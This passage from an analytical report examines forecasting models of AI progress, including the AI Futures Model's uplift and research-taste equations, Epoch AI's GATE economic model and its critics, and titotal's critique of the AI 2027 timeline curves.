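Every feedback loop adds some speed, but progress accelerates without limit only if each round more than makes up for the growing difficulty of research. The developers examine a simplified case in which AI has taken over all the research, compute is constant, and only taste improves. Research effort then grows as S^m, and the growth rate of software efficiency becomes proportional to

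S^m / S^β = S^(m − β)

If m is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If it is smaller, the growth rate falls. The length of each doubling of research taste, relative to the doubling before, is

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With the values of 0.315 and 0.248, b is about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. If b were 0.8 and the first doubling took six months, the second would take 4.8 months and the third 3.8, and the total time for all doublings would approach 30 months. Progress would reach physical limits before then.

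In 38 percent of the simulations with Lifland's original parameters, each successive doubling took less time. The other simulations could still reach superintelligence within a few years, because the full model also includes growing compute and further gains in coding.

Fairly small disagreements can reverse the sign of m − β, even between two people who work on the same model. In August, Lifland raised his median for how quickly AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and his median for the best researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo's medians were 3 and about 4. If nothing else changed, Lifland's new values would give an m of 0.29, and progress from taste alone would slow, with each doubling taking 7 percent longer than the last. Kokotajlo's would give an m of 0.38, and progress from taste alone would accelerate, with each doubling taking 11 percent less time than the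 last.

### Where the numbers come from

The best-supported inputs come from records of compute, staff numbers and test results. The developers at first had no direct measurements of how quickly AI research taste improves, so they assumed it would move through the range of human performance about as quickly as AI systems had on other measures. Lifland later raised his estimate because of an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

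The shape of the human taste distribution relies on a survey with 12 responses. The responses suggest that a standard deviation adds about the same percentage near the top of the profession as nearer the middle, as a lognormal distribution requires. The developers advise treating the survey with great caution. Estimates of current coding uplift draw partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the sampling changed from one survey to the next.

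Some parameters have no empirical basis, and the developers describe them as intuitive guesses. These include the capability that AC requires, whether expressed as a time horizon, an uplift or a company's revenue. Knowing the dates that a guess produces can also influence the guess. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at those dates when choosing their parameters in August, but Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before he set his.

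### Anchoring the model to time horizons

The developers can't tell from effective compute alone when AI could do all of a company's coding, so they need another measure. At first they used METR's time horizon. They ran the model with AI assistance turned off to estimate the company's effective compute at each past date, and matched these estimates to the time horizons of the systems released then. They then extended this relation to the time horizon they thought AC would require, which gave the effective compute at which AI could do 100 percent of coding tasks.

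Lifland originally set that requirement at about 125 years of human work and Kokotajlo at 3 years, a difference of 5.4 doublings, or about two and a half years if each doubling takes 5.5 months. Kokotajlo later reduced his figure to 1 year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which also shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. METR's measurements can inform the doubling time but not the requirement, because nobody has tasks that take a person a year or more.

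Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to AC. They also note that people disagree about whether time horizons will grow exponentially or faster as effective compute rises, and the choice between these assumptions can change the forecast a great deal. Six months earlier, METR had suggested that rough estimates of a more direct measure, such as uplift, would narrow the uncertainty more than time horizons could.

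The first method also treated recent progress as the work of humans alone, an approximation that became less accurate over time. If AI was already speeding up research, effective compute had grown more than the developers assumed, so each unit of it had improved time horizon by less. Applying the inflated rate of improvement to a simulated future that included AI assistance made AC arrive too early. The August version corrects this.

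### Anchoring to uplift and revenue

Since August the model has had two more anchors, the first of which is coding uplift. The equations that combine human and AI coding leave three quantities open: today's uplift, the spread of difficulty among coding tasks, and the capability at which AI can do all of them (the capability for AC). The spread determines whether AI takes over most tasks at about the same time or leaves many hard ones until much later. With a time-horizon or revenue anchor, the developers set the capability for AC directly. With the uplift anchor, they specify how fast uplift is growing today, and the equations then determine the capability for AC.

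The revenue anchor uses the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The August version puts the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year, so the historical relation implies that revenue grows tenfold each year. The model's developers expect slower growth and use medians of five to seven times a year. As a hypothetical example, suppose revenue is $50 billion today and a company with an AC would earn $1 trillion. Revenue would have to rise twentyfold, which takes 1.3 years if it grows tenfold a year and 1.7 years if it grows sixfold.

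Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company devotes to serving customers, so it could grow quickly without any improvement in coding. The developers can allow for this only by adjusting the growth rate by judgement. They give uplift the most weight of the three anchors because they find it easier to say how much uplift AC implies than how much revenue or how long a time horizon, and because they expect uplift's growth to stay closer to exponential. The three methods gave similar dates for AC.

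### A three-parameter model of uplift

The idea behind the uplift anchor also works without the rest of the simulation. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simple model takes the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals:

u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift, d is the doubling time and t is the time from now. Solving for the date on which uplift reaches the level required for AC, u_AC, gives

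t = d · log₂((u_AC − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, the doublings take a little over 21 months from mid-August 2026, so AC arrives in May 2028.

Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. A METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff survey, published in April, had a geometric mean of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is within this range. Starting from 1.2 instead would move AC to about May 2029, and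 starting from 4 would move it to about September 2027.

Lifland and colleagues estimate the doubling time by comparing two surveys of Anthropic employees, taken seven months apart, that gave uplifts of 1.25 and 4. The excess over 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Part of that increase came from Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Treating it as if it had arrived on trend lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

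They argue that employees' tendency to overestimate uplift wouldn't affect the doubling time unless that tendency had grown. That would be true if both surveys exaggerated the excess by the same factor, but they may not have, because the earlier figure is the median of a group selected from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. The doubling time is also very sensitive to the small starting value. If the first survey should have given 1.5 instead of 1.25, the corrected doubling time would be 4.9 months, close to Kokotajlo's choice of 5. His choice is therefore reasonable, but two surveys aren't enough to establish it.

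A commenter on the August update objected that making human coders many times faster doesn't show that AI can work without them. The model's equations support this objection. In the earlier example, where compute for AI coders was plentiful, uplift reaches 20 when AI can do 86 percent of tasks. If the company then dismissed its human coders, nobody would do the other 14 percent, and coding labour would fall to zero because tasks substitute so poorly for one another.

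The full model avoids the problem by placing AC at the point where AI can do everything and calculating the uplift there, which is 32 in the median case. Kokotajlo uses 20 in the simple version because the full model leaves out the possibility of using AI for coding tasks less efficiently than humans. The simple version therefore relies on the full model, or on judgement, to determine what uplift counts as reaching AC.

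The full model also lets the doubling time vary. The excess grows roughly exponentially when AC is far away, but doublings get shorter as AI takes over the last tasks. Faster AI research and changes in staff and compute also affect the pace.

### Why the published forecasts differ from the model's output

The developers publish the model's output alongside "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which each developer adjusts the output for factors the equations leave out. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave median dates for AC ranging from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland.

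Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier after comparing real progress with *AI 2027*, in which AC arrives at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. Real progress seemed to be running at about 75 percent of the scenario's pace, so AC would arrive 2.33 years after publication (1.75 divided by 0.75), in mid-2027. In December 2025 he had moved the model's dates a year later, partly out of caution, so his adjustments don't correct a consistent error in the model.

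Lifland's forecast was later than the model's, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model that he couldn't identify. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, which put a similar coding milestone in December 2028. He chose 2030, and he now thinks the later date was better. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the developers had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also thinks a shortage of good training data could slow progress, while the model assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms.

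Halstead thought the model's forecast was too confident, so he reduced its probability of AC by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent, and by January 2035 from almost 90 to 80 percent. He also changed the simulated takeoff time, which runs from AC to an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Automating chip design and production should make very slow takeoffs unlikely, but the model leaves it out. He therefore capped the takeoff time at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, choosing at random for each simulation. In a quarter of simulations, he also set a minimum of six months to allow for bottlenecks missing from the model.

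These adjustments are easier to defend when it's clear which way the missing factor would shift the forecast. Automated chip production can only speed up a takeoff, but unknown mistakes could make AC come earlier or later, and Lifland's case for assuming a delay relies largely on one earlier model. Publishing both forecasts at least lets readers judge the equations and the adjustments separately. Since August, all the forecasts have assumed that AI development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for the chance that governments or companies deliberately slow it down.

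### Filtering the simulations

In November 2026, new evidence contradicted the model's output too strongly for adjustments of this size to resolve. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's assessment of Anthropic into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. This matches the doubled pace divided by 1.2, the pace that would remain without AI's contribution. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November.

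The developers kept the equations and the parameter distributions but discarded every simulation that didn't match the new estimate. The remaining simulations had a median SAR date of February 2027. In a typical one, AI had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. When the developers also required an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, SAR came later, because simulations with both values had usually been accelerating less steeply. All the developers now expect SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

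Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the equations are right and only the parameters were uncertain. If the equations are wrong, the surviving simulations match the present through unusual combinations of parameters and may forecast poorly. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the parameters and the equations but couldn't establish why the model had gone wrong. Filtering also means treating METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration as an observation.

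## How do models of compute and the economy forecast automation?

The AI Futures Model simulates one company's research and leaves out most of the economy that pays for it. Other models estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that can do everything people do, then forecast when developers will have that much. The most detailed of them, Epoch AI's GATE, also simulates the world economy, which pays for the compute and grows as AI takes over more work.

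### From biological anchors to GATE

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the compute needed for transformative AI (TAI), using the human brain and evolution as reference points. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. This lifetime total is one possible anchor, and the search carried out by evolution is a far higher one. Cotra weighed several anchors and arrived at a very wide distribution centred near 10³⁶ operations. She then projected chip prices, algorithmic progress and budgets to estimate when a developer could afford that much compute, and her median was about 2050. Her projections left out the effect of AI's own revenue and discoveries on these trends.

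In 2023 Epoch AI kept this structure but replaced the brain with a scaling law. Its model estimates the loss at which an expert judge would need to read as much text as a scientific paper contains to tell a system's writing from a scientist's. After several revisions, the median date was 2029, with a 10 percent chance of a date after 2084. The model took its scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, including the rounded β of 0.28 that Besiroglu and colleagues later identified as a source of error.

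Tom Davidson's takeoff model, also from 2023, added the missing feedback loop, in which AI that can do part of the world's work raises output and speeds up research on chips and methods, leading to more compute and better AI. Davidson therefore had to estimate the compute needed for substantial automation as well as for full automation. He called the distance between the two the FLOP gap, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation. If the gap is small, AI goes quickly from doing a fifth of all tasks to doing all of them. His central estimate for full automation was 10³⁶ operations, which the model reached in the early 2040s. According to *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, that date is five years later if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way more than Davidson assumed. A commenter who tried the same change with faster settings got a delay of two or three years.

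### How GATE works

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's technical paper on its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, combines Cotra's compute requirement and Davidson's feedback with a decision-maker who chooses how much to invest. The model's three parts turn investment into effective compute, effective compute into automated tasks, and automated tasks into output.

In GATE, effective compute covers everything that the world's AI chips can do in a year, not only one training run. Money can raise it by buying chips, by paying for research on better chips, or by paying for research on better methods. Better methods improve every chip already in use, but better designs improve only the chips bought afterwards. Research follows the same kind of equation as in the AI Futures Model, with spending in place of research effort:

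g = θ · X^(−φ) · I^λ

Here X is the efficiency of chips or methods, g is its growth rate, and I is yearly research spending. The exponent λ is below 1, so doubling spending less than doubles the growth rate, and φ makes further gains harder as efficiency rises. The ratio λ/φ, the returns to research, determines how fast efficiency eventually grows relative to spending. The default for chips is 5.2, so if spending grows by 1 percent a year, efficiency eventually grows by 5.2 percent a year. For methods, the figure is 1.25 percent. An extra factor slows growth to zero as efficiency approaches a physical limit.

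Buying many chips at once is expensive because factories take time to build. If x is the number of chips bought in a year as a share of the existing stock, their average cost relative to the normal price is

((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x)

With the default values of 2 years for a and 4 for χ, buying a tenth of the existing stock of chips costs 1.3 times the normal price per chip. Buying half the stock costs 3.75 times the normal price per chip, and buying as many chips as already exist costs 10 times the normal price.

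The share of tasks that AI can do, f, depends on the effective compute used in training, C:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · log(C/C₀) / log(C₁/C₀)

The share starts at f₀, which is 10 percent, and stays there until C reaches the threshold C₀, about 10^30.5 operations. It then rises linearly with the logarithm of C, gaining 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase, until it reaches 100 percent at C₁, which is 10^36.5. A system can also do harder tasks by computing for longer when it runs, which at the default settings counts as up to 316 times as much training compute.

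Output comes from labour and capital:

Y = A · L^0.65 · K^0.35

K is ordinary capital, and A, the general level of productivity, stays constant. L combines human and AI workers across all tasks with the same type of function that the AI Futures Model uses for coding, but the substitution parameter ρ is −0.65 instead of −2, so a shortage of labour on some tasks limits L less. With unlimited AI labour on automated tasks and fixed capital, output rises relative to the starting point of 10 percent by a factor of (0.9/(1 − f))^1.65 if people can move freely to the remaining tasks, or 0.9/(1 − f) if they can't move at all.

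| Tasks automated | Output, if people can move | Output, if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 50 percent | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 90 percent | 38 | 9 |

Most of the gain from automation comes once few tasks still need people. This gives investors a reason to spend heavily long before AI earns much.

GATE assigns the investment decisions to a social planner, an imaginary ruler who wants people to consume as much as possible over time. The planner maximises

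∫ e^(−(β − n)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

where c is consumption per person, n is population growth, and β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5 percent a year). With η at 1.45, an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and divides compute between training AI and running it. A numerical search adjusts all these choices together over 160 simulated years. Unless the user switches on uncertainty, the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually do every task.

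### One extra dollar

At the start of the simulation, a dollar buys chips that perform about 10¹⁸ operations a year, based on Nvidia's H100 processor at roughly $40,000. If the world is already buying chips equal to half its existing stock in a year, one more chip costs (1 + a·x)^(χ−1), or 2³, times the normal price. The last dollar then buys only an eighth as much as it normally would, adding 1.25 × 10¹⁷ operations a year.

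The planner can use this compute to run AI workers or to train a better system. On the hardest task that AI can already do, one worker needs about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a year, so the dollar pays for 16 workers. The hardest task of all needs 10²⁴ operations a year, so one worker would cost $8 million at this price, even if a capable system existed. Training lets AI do harder tasks once C passes the threshold. Both uses raise output, and the planner reinvests part of the gain. The chips lose 30 percent of their capacity each year, but the trained system remains.

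The starting values make this loop very fast. The planner begins with 10²⁸ operations a year of usable compute, while the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁵. If the planner devoted all existing chips to training, C would reach the threshold in about a year without any new purchases, and the equations include no penalty for such a switch. Real companies have customers, contracts and competing projects, so much of GATE's early acceleration may come from giving one planner control of all the world's AI chips.

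### Where the numbers come from

In its documentation, Epoch AI names four parameters as the most important: the compute needed for full automation, the FLOP gap, and the returns to each of the two kinds of research. The table also includes three parameters that determine how much bottlenecks slow growth.

| Parameter | Default | Range considered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for full automation | 10^36.5 | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ | Cotra's biological anchors |
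| FLOP gap, as a share of the distance from the largest run in 2025 to full automation | 55 percent | 40 to 80 percent | Judgement, using projections of what AI could do within a decade |
| Returns to chip research | 5.2 | 4.3 to 7.1 | Davidson's estimate from graphics processors, 2006 to 2022 |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 0.5 to 3 | Studies of several kinds of software |
| Substitution between tasks, ρ | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Estimates for whole economies |
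| Steepness of chip costs, χ | 4 | 3 to 5 | Judgement that chip production is hard to expand |
| Adjustment time for chips, a | 2 years | 1 to 4 years | Construction times of 635 chip factories |

The newest of these models therefore still takes its most important number from the oldest. Epoch AI calls this number highly uncertain and allows it to vary by eight orders of magnitude.

### What GATE predicts

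Epoch AI's launch announcement for *GATE* (2025) reports that even with conservative assumptions, the world could assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, but it gives no single date for full automation. In the model, while automation is under way, the economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as the recent average of about 3 percent a year.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that with the default settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output, and the economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of tasks. By comparison, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 percent to US output over ten years.

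Potlogea and Ho consider the 2027 figure extremely unlikely, and they tried three additions that might make the model's forecasts less extreme. One makes research less rewarding, because companies capture only part of its benefits. Another has investors assign a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks. The third prevents workers from changing tasks. The first hardly affected investment in 2025, and adding the second lowered it from 24 to about 15 percent of output. With all three, the simulated economy still grew by 12 percent a year once AI did 40 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent around full automation.

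Epoch AI describes these figures as conditional forecasts, which hold only if the assumptions do, rather than its own forecasts. It recommends using GATE for qualitative patterns, and changing the settings slightly when a result looks odd, because the numerical search sometimes fails. Results for the period after full automation are especially unreliable. In the model, training serves mainly to automate more human tasks, so it stops when none are left, although better AI might by then be doing things no human can.

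### Predicted and actual investment

The investment figure for 2025 was the first major prediction that anyone could check, and it was far too high. The starting values included about $200 billion of spending by major AI companies in 2024. If that had doubled each year, it would have reached $400 billion in 2025 and $800 billion in 2026, or 1.6 and 3.2 percent of $25 trillion.

In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs, Google's AI chips, with the computing power of two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At GATE's starting price, those chips would be worth $80 billion, or $320 billion for a year at that pace. Total shipments from all suppliers would have to be nearly 80 times Broadcom's to match the prediction.

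Potlogea and Ho argue that the planner spends so much because AI that could do all human work would be so valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and such AI would capture much of that value, so bringing it forward even slightly is worth a great deal. They suggest that real investors may spend less because of fear of regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and conformism, and they concede that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. They can't identify the main cause, but they take the gap in spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

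That inference is weak. Kydland and Prescott also counted a mismatch in their model's favour, but they had a theory of which missing shocks would produce it. The possible causes of GATE's mismatch include errors in the model itself, and one obvious candidate is its assumption that the planner is certain of full automation. Kydland and Prescott compared testing a model to checking a thermometer at known temperatures, and GATE is wrong on a case where the answer is known.

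### What reviewers objected to

The economist Ben Golub, in a review on Epoch AI's website, praised the model's distinction between hardware progress, which improves only new chips, and software progress, which improves all chips. His main worry was that the model holds ρ constant. AI that handles routine work today may make experienced staff more valuable, then later supervise or replace them, and he thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changes over time. The paper lists the single fixed parameter among its limitations but doesn't test an alternative.

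Golub also found several formulas unexplained, above all the adjustment costs for ordinary capital. The paper justifies those costs by citing earlier economic studies. It makes the costs for chips steeper because chip production depends on specialised equipment and materials. That dependence supports making chips harder to expand than ordinary capital, but not the particular exponent of 4.

Golub also questioned how GATE treats the cost of running AI. Large systems usually cost more per token, whereas GATE assumes that a system with more training needs less compute for hard tasks. In the equations, if a task requires ten times the training compute of the best system, that system needs 100 times as much compute to do the task as a system trained for it would. Both can be true if the larger system needs far fewer tokens. Golub guessed that this was what the paper meant, but he wanted the argument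 and its evidence written out.

His last objection is that the paper considers only the planner's ideal choices. He wanted to see how taxes and subsidies would change the results, and thought they would be easy to add. The paper lists a tax on chips and a subsidy for research among the scenarios users can explore, and acknowledges that the model leaves out competition between companies. Its research add-on assumes that companies do too little research. Golub pointed out that companies also ignore some of the dangers they create, so slower development might be better for society.

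Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher whose uplift estimate appeared earlier, thought GATE's forecasts were far too conservative. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median. In his view, the model in effect leaves out superhuman AI, which could do research faster and might build chip factories faster or find a way to do without them. GATE's research equation supports this criticism. Its only input is money, so AI speeds up research only by making the world richer, whereas in the AI Futures Model AI does the research itself. Potlogea and Ho confirm that GATE can't produce very rapid software progress unless the whole economy also grows at absurd rates, such as 1,000 percent a year.

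In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin had the opposite complaint. Before and after reading the paper, both put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand. They saw little justification for the curve that links compute to automation. When Fradkin lowered the FLOP gap from 55 to 40 percent, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. With the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, Benzell still got 10 percent growth in 2030. He would replace the planner with a savings rate that users set, since governments and owners of capital will decide how much the world reinvests.

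GATE's forecasts could be too fast in the first years, because the model leaves out robots and the slow spread of new technology, and too slow later, because it leaves out AI researchers. These errors may not cancel, so criticism from both sides doesn't necessarily justify the moderate confidence in the model that Potlogea and Ho draw from it.

### Calibrating an event that has never happened

Some of GATE's parameters come directly from data, including world output, the size of the workforce and the price of chips. Others make the model match present conditions. For software research, Epoch AI starts with yearly spending of $5 billion, efficiency growth of 70 percent a year and a λ of 0.14, then solves the research equation for the remaining constant:

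θ = 0.7 / (5 × 10⁹)^0.14 ≈ 0.031

It sets the initial share of automated tasks in a similar way, so that spending on compute in the model matches compute's real share of world output. The 10 percent therefore depends on the other assumptions, including ρ. Matching today's growth rate also doesn't test the exponents, which control how growth changes later.

The compute needed for full automation is harder to estimate. The automation curve is flat below the threshold, so requirements of 10³³ and 10⁴¹ operations fit the record up to 2025 equally well. Epoch AI expects training compute to grow by about five orders of magnitude a decade, and at that rate the higher requirement would be met 16 years after the lower one. Rising automation would eventually narrow the range, but it couldn't show that the curve continues to 100 percent. In GATE's uncertainty add-on, for example, the possible futures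 follow the same curve until some level off, and investors can't tell which future they are in until then.

The evidence on ρ comes from economies in which no kind of labour was ever close to unlimited. The studies behind the default imply values from about −1.2 to −0.15. When AI does half of all tasks, the output formula above gives a doubling of output at −1.2 and a 19-fold increase at −0.15.

Epoch AI hopes to build a version of the model with markets in place of the planner. It would predict wages and interest rates, which depend partly on what people expect, so researchers could compare its predictions with real prices long before full automation. A mismatch could mean either that the model is wrong or that investors are wrong about AI.

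## What must hold for a fitted model to work beyond its data?

GATE's starting values matched the world economy and its spending on compute, but its first checkable forecast was far too high. Besides matching past data, a good forecast depends on five conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold: the curve has the right shape, the relationships stay the same, the data can separate one cause from another, the inputs are correct, and the model makes some allowance for whatever its equations leave out.

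### Curves that agree on the past

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model put Automated Coder (AC) in 2029. It assumed that time horizons grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling coming more easily than the last. When he switched to exponential growth and changed nothing else, AC moved to 2034. With exponential growth and a faster starting pace of one doubling every 4 months, AC moved to 2030.

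The older *AI 2027* model used a simple form of the same assumption. It began in 2025 with a time horizon of 15 minutes (at 80 percent success) and a first doubling of 4.5 months, and made each doubling take 10 percent less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take

4.5 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite less than four years after the start. The table compares this curve with exponential growth and leaves out any effect of AI on research.

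| Time since the start | Exponential growth | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | 9,900 hours (about 5 years of work) |
| 4 years | 406 hours | Infinite |

After one year the curves differ by about a fifth. METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than twice its estimate, so a forecaster with measurements this imprecise couldn't tell the curves apart until some time in the second year. The forecasts for the third year differ by a factor of about 150.

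The case for faster growth is mostly conceptual. One argument is that going from one-month projects to two-month projects seems to take fewer new skills than going from one day to two. Another is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would seem to have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually speed up. But METR scores absolute success, not success relative to people, so such an AI would still have a finite time horizon if its success rate kept falling as tasks got longer, as people's does. Even if this second argument is right, it doesn't show when growth would speed up.

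The data don't settle the dispute. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the doubling time fell from 7 months in METR's original estimate to about 3.5 months for recent systems, which raises yearly growth from 3.3-fold to about tenfold. Either a straight line that became steeper once or a curve that steepens continuously would produce that change.

### titotal's critique of *AI 2027*

In 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the *AI 2027* timeline models, which forecast when a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to AC, will arrive. The forecasters gave the accelerating curve a probability of about 40 percent, and fixed the 10 percent reduction in every simulation without explaining the number. The starting time horizon hardly matters on this curve, because the date of infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of reduction. When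 a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. Under the formula above, if a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of 10 years of work, this change delays the accelerating curve by eight months and the exponential one by more than 13 years.

titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three parameters. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a few months. To show how much freedom 11 data points leave, titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend, while endorsing none of them. The two right-hand columns use the requirements that two of the *AI 2027* forecasters had chosen.

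| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months of work | Reaches 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20 percent shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle, steady acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

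In August 2026 Kokotajlo still expected AC to be more than a year away, so the two fastest curves were too fast, but the remaining curves still span a wide range.

Other objections concerned how the model treated evidence. When titotal ran the model's equation for AI's effect on research speed backwards, it gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI had been slowing researchers down. One forecaster estimated that AI tools had since made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster. The forecasters' preferred method started by fitting an S-shaped curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, to find when AI would reach 1.5, their estimate of the best human's score. They had to guess the curve's ceiling and chose 2.0. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached 1.5. The simulation didn't use the fitted date, because the forecasters entered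 their own.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied within days and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model's typical output, and withdrew one of their arguments for faster growth. They defended guessing the ceiling on RE-Bench because an unconstrained fit levelled off near 0.5, although known solutions already scored 1.0. They conceded that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible. Their main defence was that nobody could yet validate every important factor against data, and that leaving a factor out is also a judgement. They argued that even someone very confident that time horizons don't accelerate by themselves should give a superhuman coder more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

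A reader answered that the technical details looked like free parameters tuned to match the forecasters' intuitions. Lifland said he had tried not to tune them but had probably done so to some extent, and he agreed that so many free parameters are a reason for distrust. Before the critique appeared, he had prepared an updated version of the model that treated the 10 percent as uncertain and gave median dates of 2029 and 2030.

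The reply is right that a plain exponential rules out acceleration, which is a strong claim to base on 11 data points. That justifies including faster growth as a possibility, but it doesn't justify one particular curve with a fixed rate. The later uplift anchor partly avoids the dispute, since Lifland and colleagues no longer have to decide what time horizon AC requires.

### When the relationship itself changes

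Even a curve that was right for the past can stop applying. The best-known version of this problem in economics is the Lucas critique, published by Robert Lucas in 1976, which says that a policy can change the relationship used to recommend it. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might use the fitted curve to trade a little more inflation for more jobs. But the curve depended on what workers and employers expected. Once they see that the government is raising inflation on purpose, they build it into wages, and the extra jobs disappear. Lucas's remedy was to model things the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Kydland and Prescott followed this approach when they took the weight people place on leisure from household surveys.

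A limit on pretraining loss would face the same problem. If companies responded as Kaplan fears, by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, models with a given pretraining loss would be more capable than before. Any forecast that used past data to convert loss into capability would then be too low.

The relationship between loss and capability may already have changed, even without any limit. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, measures of capability did not speed up as much. A straight line from loss to capability, fitted to the earlier period, would have predicted a proportional speedup in capability.

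The clearest break so far came in 2024, when developers began training reasoning systems with large-scale reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Every system that advanced the frontier after their cutoff was a reasoning system. They had chosen the least favourable date, just before the change, but a forecaster at the time couldn't have known that.

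Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, scored the curve's predictions over the following six months, then added an observation and repeated this. On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest. Reasoning systems started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

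The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a system only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not what developers had been training for. The other three consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. A model fitted to them may reflect a change in what developers train systems to do more than a change in AI generally. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, so Epoch AI could have missed an acceleration.

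A change of method might also give progress a one-time boost. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1 to 50 percent of its training compute increases it fifty-fold, but can then only double it once more on the same budget. If the acceleration ended there, it would have brought the old trend forward by less than a year.

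Kokotajlo found this plausible in December 2025 and expected growth to fall back towards its long-run rate. It hadn't done so by April. Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the AI Futures Project found that new systems were keeping up the fast pace. METR later found a further acceleration at Anthropic, which also counts against a single push in 2024 but doesn't rule out a second one.

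### Why compute and better methods are hard to separate

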